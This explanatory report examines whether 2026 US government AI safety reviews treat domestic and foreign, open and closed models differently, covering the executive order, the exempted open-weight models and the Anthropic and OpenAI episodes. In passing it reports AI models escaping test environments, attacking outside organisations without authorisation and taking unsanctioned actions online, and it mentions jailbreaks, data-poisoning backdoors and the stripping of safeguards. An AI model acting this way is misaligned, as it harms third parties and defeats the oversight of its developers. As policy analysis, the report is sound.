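# Whether government AI safety reviews should treat domestic and foreign models differently

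## Background: what a government review does and how a model can fall outside it

A government AI safety review is a set of tests that a public body runs on an AI model to find out whether it could help cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments aim these reviews at frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. The reviews are new, mostly voluntary, and do not cover every powerful model. According to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the White House settled a framework in August 2026 under which American companies submit their most hacking-capable models before release, unless the models are available for download. Many of the strongest downloadable models come from China, so an American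 company may go through a government test that a Chinese competitor skips.

### Who tests, and with what access

In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick formed it out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its earlier assessments carry the older name.

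The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after launch. According to AISI's *About*, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Testers want more access to a commercial model than ordinary customers have, who use it through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends it requests) with the developer's filters in place. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff evaluate models before public release and continue assessing them afterwards, in classified settings if necessary. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters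 meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. This is useful because when a model refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one. By the time of the May agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

In one exercise that both institutes use, the model starts with a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and is scored on how far it gets through a 32-step attack. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all the steps. Testers measure safeguards separately, by checking how readily the publicly available version, with its filters on, helps with something it should refuse.

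The results then go to people who may or may not act on them. UK AISI shares its findings with developers and with British and allied government officials. CAISI's agreements aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to make changes. Some results also reach the public. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

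Where the government does compel companies, it uses other channels. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had broken through their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). After that order, companies may feel less free to decline a voluntary review, and Ramkumar reported that industry executives have said bypassing it would be risky.

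### Testing before release and testing after it

A pre-release review needs the developer's cooperation, because the developer controls the only copies of the model until launch. A June 2026 executive order provides for companies to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release. If testers find something alarming during that time, the developer can still delay the launch, strengthen the filters or limit who gets access.

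A government can assess a model after release without the developer's help. It can buy access like any other customer, or download a copy if the model is available for download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from a public website, ran it on its own cloud servers and finished its report on 8 July.

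So a model can be exempt from review before release and still undergo a government test. The exemption means only that nobody asks the developer to submit the model in advance. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, ten days after the White House presented its framework to companies, and NIST also lists it among the subjects of CAISI's work. But a test after release can come too late to keep people from getting the model. GLM-5.2 had already been available for about three weeks when CAISI finished its work.

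A review can also follow a model's launch quickly. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to offer it for download by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the planned download date. Testing this early made the assessment less thorough, because the way the model was hosted at that stage limited the institutes to a selection of their cyber evaluations.

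### What a company gets when it downloads a model

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

An insurance company that wants software to summarise its customers' claims could subscribe to a closed model, but every claim would then travel to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Or it could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot AI, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and gives the commands for installing the serving software and starting the model. It also includes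 a sample request, which goes to "localhost", the computer's name for itself. At one byte per parameter the files would fill 2.8 terabytes, so the insurer needs a rack of specialised processors. But once the model is running, the claims travel only between the insurer's staff and its own machines, and Moonshot receives none of them.

This holds only for a company that hosts the model itself. If the insurer used Moonshot's own online service, its data would go to Moonshot. Self-hosting also carries some risk. One set of loading instructions on the download page turns on a setting that lets code packaged with the model run on the insurer's computers. A careful IT department would read that code first.

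The privacy that protects the insurer also protects a criminal, because Moonshot cannot see what either does with the model. Nor can it ban a user or take the model back. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which training builds into the weights, from system-level ones, such as a separate program that screens requests. System-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy arrives without them. Model-level safeguards come with the weights, but UK AISI notes that a user who has the weights can often reverse these safeguards easily. An order like the one Anthropic received in June works because Anthropic controls access to its model. No developer has comparable control over an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have already copied, whether the model is American or Chinese.

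### Three ways of drawing the line

A rule about who must submit a model for review can depend on the developer's country, how the developer releases the model, or what the model can do. According to Ramkumar, the August framework combines all three and applies to closed American models that are state-of-the-art at hacking.

Country is the easiest of these to specify. Governments use it as a rough proxy for things such as whether officials can compel the company to answer questions and whether a rival state could pressure it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign companies to UK AISI, yet the institute gets leading models before release. Ownership can also be unclear. If an American firm downloads a Chinese model, trains it further and sells access to the result, someone has to decide whose model it is.

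Whether a model's weights are open or closed is a better guide to whether anyone can still repair or withdraw it after launch, but that status can change within weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The model was in effect closed until the weights were released. A rule that covers only closed models therefore has to specify when a model's status is determined.

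Ability is the criterion closest to the danger itself, but somebody must measure it before anyone knows whether the rule applies. The threshold can also be fixed, or it can rise with each new leading model. On cyber tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If open-weight models keep following at that distance, they would reach a fixed threshold some months after the leaders. But if the threshold is "state of the art", a model that stays half a year behind never reaches it, even once it can do everything that got the earlier leaders tested.

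These choices can affect domestic and foreign models unequally, even if the rule never mentions nationality. For example, a US rule might require developers to submit any closed model with state-of-the-art hacking ability for review before releasing it. The table compares this rule with one that covers every model above a fixed level of ability, open or closed.

| Kind of model, seen from the US | Example | Rule for closed, state-of-the-art models | Rule for all models above a fixed level |
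|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic closed | Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Covered | Covered, usually first |
| Domestic open | Nvidia's downloadable models | Exempt | Covered on reaching the level |
| Foreign closed | GLM-5.3 in its first two weeks | Covered only if it matches the leaders | Covered on reaching the level, but the developer may not cooperate |
| Foreign open | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Exempt | Covered on reaching the level, but the developer may not cooperate |

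In 2026 the imagined rule for closed models would fall almost entirely on the top row. The most cyber-capable models in UK AISI's tests have consistently been closed, and CAISI's comparisons put the strongest American models well ahead of the Chinese ones it examined. American firms would face the delay and the work of supporting the tests, while the makers of GLM and DeepSeek would face neither. The rule wouldn't cover Nvidia either, so it doesn't simply favour foreign firms. The burden is uneven because America's best models are closed and China's best-known ones are open. If a Chinese company took the lead with a closed model, the same wording would cover it, at least on paper. Even the fixed-level rule would reach American firms first because they are ahead, so an uneven burden is weak evidence that a rule discriminates by origin.

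Some differences mean more scrutiny for foreign models. The centre's mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers the abilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but it calls for a search for foreign influence and backdoors only in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A Chinese open-weight model can thus avoid a test before release and then face this search because of its nationality.

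Comparing the four kinds of model helps show which of these differences in treatment, if any, security justifies. A domestic open-weight model and a foreign one of equal ability differ only in origin. A criminal who wants help with a break-in gets much the same tool from either, so a different rule needs a reason based on origin, perhaps a greater chance of hidden behaviour or a developer whom officials cannot reach. A domestic closed model and a domestic open one have the same origin, so the argument for treating them differently has to be about control after release.

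Governments also have other motives, which should be considered separately. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two possible reasons why the administration left open-weight models out. The first was that a safety review achieves little when any user can remove the safeguards. The second, which it described as more likely to be the bigger reason, was that the administration wants American companies to build more open models and compete with China's. Only the first is a security argument, and it applies equally to Nvidia's models and Moonshot's.

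## Establishing what the rule covers: the US framework of 2026

Two texts govern the American review, an executive order and a framework that the White House has kept secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to write the framework, which contains the working details, and the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline. Outsiders know about the framework's coverage mostly from people who heard officials describe it at a meeting on 4 August. This matters for the question of foreign models because the order contains no exemptions, and the only evidence of any comes from accounts of the framework.

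### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. It first requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks) to develop classified benchmarks of how well a model can hack. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director designates models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

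The agencies must then design a voluntary framework that gives developers three options. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model, under rules on confidentiality and security, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

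The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. News reports often leave out this partner stage. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), an AFP story, described the window as 30 days before public release. But the order sets no length for the partner stage. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and to its trusted partners on 31 March, the public launch could come in May without the government having exceeded its 30 days.

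An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed version set a much shorter window and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies consult. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry and considered the two texts otherwise practically the same. He thought companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

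Section 3(c) of the signed order addresses that fear by stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. However, the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

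The order's opening praises American developers, but section 3 refers to "AI models" and "AI developers" without mentioning nationality or distinguishing open-weight models from closed ones. The NSA's director could therefore designate a Chinese model that anyone can download, although the designation would not oblige its maker to do anything. For the same reason, officials could probably drop the framework's exemptions without a new order from the president.

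### What officials told companies on 4 August

On 3 August the White House confirmed that the framework was ready, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day officials described the framework to staff from leading AI companies. AFP listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta as the companies reported to have attended.

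Accounts of the meeting appeared within a day. Ramkumar, in the Wall Street Journal, relied on people familiar with the matter. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relied on three anonymous sources who knew the policy. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), in the conservative Daily Signal, also used unnamed sources who knew about the meeting. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and AFP published second-hand accounts, based on reports from Bloomberg and Axios respectively.

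| Account | What the review covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ramkumar (Wall Street Journal) | Closed, proprietary US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability | Open-weight models, including those of US companies such as Nvidia |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues (Politico) | Top products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Open-source and open-weight models |
| The Standard (from Bloomberg) | The most advanced US models | Open-weight models from Chinese competitors |
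| TechCentral.ie (AFP, from Axios) | Closed models, with no nationality given | Open models |
| Mitchell (Daily Signal) | Advanced frontier models | Open-weight models, for the time being |

All five accounts leave open-weight models out. This is good evidence of what officials said at the meeting but weaker evidence of what the framework's text says, since the reporters were asking about the same meeting and may have shared some sources.

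The Journal emphasizes American open models and Bloomberg emphasizes Chinese ones, but the two reports are compatible. An exemption for Nvidia's models does not imply a test for Moonshot AI's, or the reverse. Politico's report covers both, because it describes an exemption for open models in general and mentions Chinese developers among those making them. The framework most likely exempts open-weight models wherever they come from, which would include those of Mistral, a French company. On this point, the framework is origin-neutral, meaning that it treats a model the same way whatever its developer's country.

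It is less clear which closed models the framework covers. Ramkumar's sources thought that the White House and the companies might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. According to Mitchell, some people in the industry left the meeting feeling that they had received little guidance, though others said this was because officials meant to keep revising the framework. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under the Bush administration, told Mitchell that no one really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

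Security incidents were a reason, unrelated to nationality, to begin with the leading American companies. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations in three incidents. These were closed models from companies that the framework covers. But the incidents happened during testing, so a government check in the last weeks before launch may come too late to prevent similar ones.

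The exemption for open models may not last. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell. Around the same time, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in Las Vegas that the government intended to support open-source AI in the United States and that such models had a "tremendous role", according to The Standard. A government could support open models and still test the strongest of them. But Cairncross was talking about American open models, and an exemption based on openness helps Chinese developers just as much.

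### Where a closed Chinese model falls

Most of the argument about the framework concerns Chinese models that anyone can download. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, however, so the exemption for open-weight models cannot apply to it. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that the company launched the model in mid-November and claimed that it rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

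Press reports leave it unclear whether the review covers Qwen4-Max. Ramkumar reported in the Journal that the framework applies to closed "U.S. models", which would exclude Qwen4-Max because Alibaba is Chinese. Politico's description focuses on US developers, which also suggests that Qwen4-Max is excluded. But AFP's version of the Axios report says the review applies to closed models, without mentioning nationality. Qwen4-Max would then be covered if its hacking ability were high enough, and Alibaba's claim about general performance doesn't show whether it is.

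The Journal's wording is probably the better guide because it is the most specific of the accounts and comes from the newspaper's own sources, whereas AFP was summarising another outlet. Still, "U.S." might be a criterion in the text, or it might only describe the companies that officials had in mind when they spoke. Only the government and the firms that have seen the framework can check which is true.

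The two readings differ little in practice. Even if the framework has no nationality test, the review starts when a developer volunteers, and Alibaba would have to give an unreleased flagship model to a process in which the NSA decides what counts as dangerous. The benchmarks are classified, and the order lets officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Alibaba might never learn how its model scored. The company seems to have little reason to volunteer, and Beijing little reason to let it. The American government could still buy access to Qwen4-Max and test it after release.

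If Ramkumar's wording is right, the framework's rule for closed models is origin-based, meaning that it treats a model differently because of its developer's country. If an American model and a Chinese model had the same hacking ability and the same kind of paid access, officials would expect only the American developer to submit its model before launch. For open-weight models, American and Chinese developers get the same exemption.

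### How voluntary the review is

The order sets no penalty for declining and includes an explicit no-licensing clause. Ramkumar reported that executives still saw a risk in declining, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. Two episodes in June help explain why.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company described the directive the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive relied on export-control powers and applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

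The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique it reviewed was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

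The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the 18 days as a period of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

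Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations. The episode therefore shows that a company can cooperate before launch and still lose its product afterwards. It is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for skipping government review.

Two weeks later, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners whose participation the company had disclosed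 to the government. OpenAI also argued that this kind of access process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and cited the order's clause on licensing.

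A dispute over early access followed in mid-July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases. Under the order, developers and officials are supposed to select trusted partners together, so if CNBC's sources were right, the government had gone beyond its terms.

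*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. In Conner's view, the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's consent two weeks later shows that the threat works. The timing fits this account, but OpenAI said it agreed because it thought a short preview was the surest route to a wide release.

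The law gives companies more protection than this suggests, at least in principle. An analysis on the legal site Just Security concluded that the administration could not have imposed mandatory preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Even the Fable directive may have had a weak legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's executive power blog called the export-control regulations a "strained fit" for it. A control category for model weights might have brought the models directly under the regulations, but the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one in May 2025.

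However, a good legal case is of limited use to a company whose main product is offline. Anthropic complied within hours of receiving the letter, and OpenAI yielded to a request that had no legal force. The review is legally voluntary for the leading American developers, but declining it would be risky.

That pressure exists because these companies are American. Their staff, servers and many of their customers are within reach of the Commerce Department, and they need the government's goodwill in other matters. Alibaba has much less to lose by ignoring the same invitation, so even identical wording for every developer would put the most pressure on domestic ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful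 of companies.

### The position in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished in the autumn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to release the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. CBS News reported the next day that it had still not been released. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in mid-October, listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose some of its early access to American models.

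The White House opened a second track on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

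The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls, including some meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

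The accord does not replace the August framework. It commits companies to hiring their own auditors, whereas the framework provides for the government to test particular models. Its signatories include Nvidia, whose open-weight models the framework exempts, and Meta, which might not have to submit anything under the framework. American makers of open models have thus taken on some safety commitments alongside makers of closed ones. All the signatories are American, so the accord places no comparable commitments on Alibaba, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Published accounts of the accord and its deadlines do not mention any change to the exemption for open-weight models. The last known official statement on extending the review to those models is the 4 August remark that it was under consideration.

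## Deciding which dangers the review should look for

Whether the exemption for open-weight models leaves a gap in the American review depends on which dangers the review is meant to catch. Some dangers come from what a model can do and are the same whoever built it. The developer's country matters in itself only for dangers that come from who built the model.

### Dangers from ability and dangers from origin

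A criminal can use a model that writes working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) just as well whether engineers in San Francisco or Beijing trained it. The same is true of a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Models that act without permission are also a danger wherever they are trained. Yao (2026), in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, cites a UK AISI report of 19 occasions during testing when AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading American models.

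The dangers that come from origin are more varied. A developer, or a state pressuring it, could train a model to behave badly in particular circumstances, for instance by writing weaker code for certain users. But origin is an imperfect guide even to these dangers. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) mentioned American studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. Anyone who can get that many documents into a company's training data might be able to do the same, so an American model could carry someone else's backdoor.

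State pressure is a matter of law and politics. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) points to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Rules from 2021 also require Chinese companies to report security flaws to the authorities before disclosing them to the public. Chinese intelligence services could therefore learn how to exploit a model before its users know about the weakness, and testing the model would not reveal this reporting requirement.

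Whether data goes abroad depends mainly on where the model runs, and a company that downloads a model and hosts it itself sends no data to the developer. Remler accepts this but argues that local hosting doesn't fix other problems, including political bias in the weights and a greater tendency to obey instructions that an attacker has planted. Testers can measure the second defect, known as agent hijacking, in any model, and it may result from carelessness as easily as from policy.

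Dependence on a supplier is a slower danger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Their joint report says new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Beijing cannot delete a model that an American firm has already downloaded, but it could withhold later versions from a firm that built its software around Chinese models and expected them to keep improving. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, described this risk to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

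China seems to have much the same worries about American models. Lohn suggested that the Chinese Communist Party may fear relying on foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, which gave every foreign customer a reason to worry about American suppliers. A model's origin matters to a review because of the relationship between the reviewer's government and the developer's, so American and Chinese reviewers could reasonably suspect different models.

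Hidden behaviour is the only danger arising from a model's origin that officials can look for directly by testing the model. To judge the others, they have to examine the developer's legal obligations, where the model runs and the terms of supply.

### What the American review tests

As far as is publicly known, the August framework does not test for any of the dangers that come from a model's origin. The executive order behind it calls for classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not call for checks on whether a model contains a backdoor, where its users' data goes or whether its supplier could cut them off. CAISI does look for hidden behaviour in adversaries' models, but under its own mandate.

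Of the dangers that come from a model's abilities, the order covers only hacking. Experts at the think tank IAPS called this focus understandable but noted that the order does not say which factors will set the threshold. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for testing every model for cyber risks, bioweapons risks and loss of human control. A benchmark of hacking skill would also miss a model's tendency to hack unasked. The models that broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 had both the skill and that tendency.

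So an exempt Chinese model is not tested for hacking ability, and the review does not check the American models it covers for backdoors. Since hacking ability is equally dangerous whatever its source, the developer's country alone cannot explain why the government would test one model and skip another of equal skill. The most plausible explanation is America's lead in AI.

### The argument from the domestic lead

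Suppose that in January government testers notice that an American company's unreleased model has become able to find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. Trusted partners get early access and use the model to find the flaws in their own systems, and software makers release fixes. In July a Chinese model that anyone can download reaches the same level, but by then the hospitals have fixed most of the flaws it would find. Officials would have learned little from testing the Chinese model in advance that they had not already learned in January.

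On this argument, a government with few testers should assign them to whichever company reaches each dangerous ability first. The executive order doesn't state this reasoning, but several of its provisions fit it. Besides the early access for trusted partners, it sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

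The argument holds only if American companies stay ahead by a dependable margin, defenders use the lead time, and the models that follow are no more dangerous than the leading models were at the same level of ability.

American companies were still ahead in 2026, though estimates of the margin vary. In June, Remler estimated that Chinese models had been 3 to 12 months behind over the previous two years. In July, The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* put the leading Chinese models 6 to 10 months behind. The House committees concluded in November that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September, an American developer reported that this model could build complete exploits on its own at about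 the level of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Five months is close to six, so this example is better evidence that the lead is short than that it has disappeared. Other evidence is a bigger problem for the argument. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says that a Chinese model released in June may already have matched Mythos at cybersecurity, and that its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. If both claims are true, the gap in hacking ability was only a couple of months, and American limits on chip exports may do less to preserve the lead than their supporters hope.

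Anthropic says that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or put them ahead. A company that learns by copying tends to stay behind the company it copies, which supports the argument. But each public launch of an American model also gives the followers new material to copy. An overall American lead can also hide exceptions. Remler warns that Chinese systems might excel at particular high-risk tasks, and tests of American hacking models would not reveal that a company had pulled ahead in biology alone.

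It is harder to use the time well than to gain it. The order gave officials 30 days to form the clearinghouse, but a fix protects a hospital only once someone installs it. Warnings may also fail to reach everyone who needs them. According to the House committees, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear whether earlier American testing could have prevented this. American officials and developers choose their partners, and a bank in Seoul has no guarantee of being included.

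Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while building defences would take several years at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as a best case. If he is right, a warning five months ahead would help in deciding whether to release a model but would leave far too little time to prepare the public.

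The assumption that followers are no more dangerous is the weakest of the three. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from general release and choose who used it, but Zhipu published its comparable model for anyone to download, which gave far more people access to the same ability. The House committees say that removing the safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Officials who tested Mythos Preview early would have learned what the Chinese model could do, but not who would be able to use it.

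Followers may also start with weaker safeguards. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. On one set of dangerous biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% in later releases, and that of ByteDance's fell from 96% to 7%. Both rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Only tests of the Chinese models could reveal these problems, and a developer seems more likely to fix a problem when it knows someone will check.

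However, this objection applies to openness and poor safety work in any country, so the argument from the lead fails for Nvidia's open-weight models for the same reason it fails for Zhipu's.

The remaining argument is a good reason to test the leading models first, but not to test only those. Officials still need to know when a trailing model has reached a dangerous level and how easily people can misuse it. The argument also doesn't depend on the leaders being American. If an Alibaba model became the most capable at hacking, American officials should, by the same reasoning, test it first.

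### Who wants which models reviewed

The argument over reviewing open-weight models became public in July 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's launch prompted the technology industry to defend open models while the Trump administration was considering measures such as sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation.

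The industry's letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. On security, it argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models that they can run and study themselves. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

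The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", and favours benchmarking, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protections based on demonstrated harm. It takes no position on government review before release and does not mention China. Remler criticised the omission of China in an August follow-up, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). A company could sign the letter and support a mandatory test for the most capable open models without contradicting itself.

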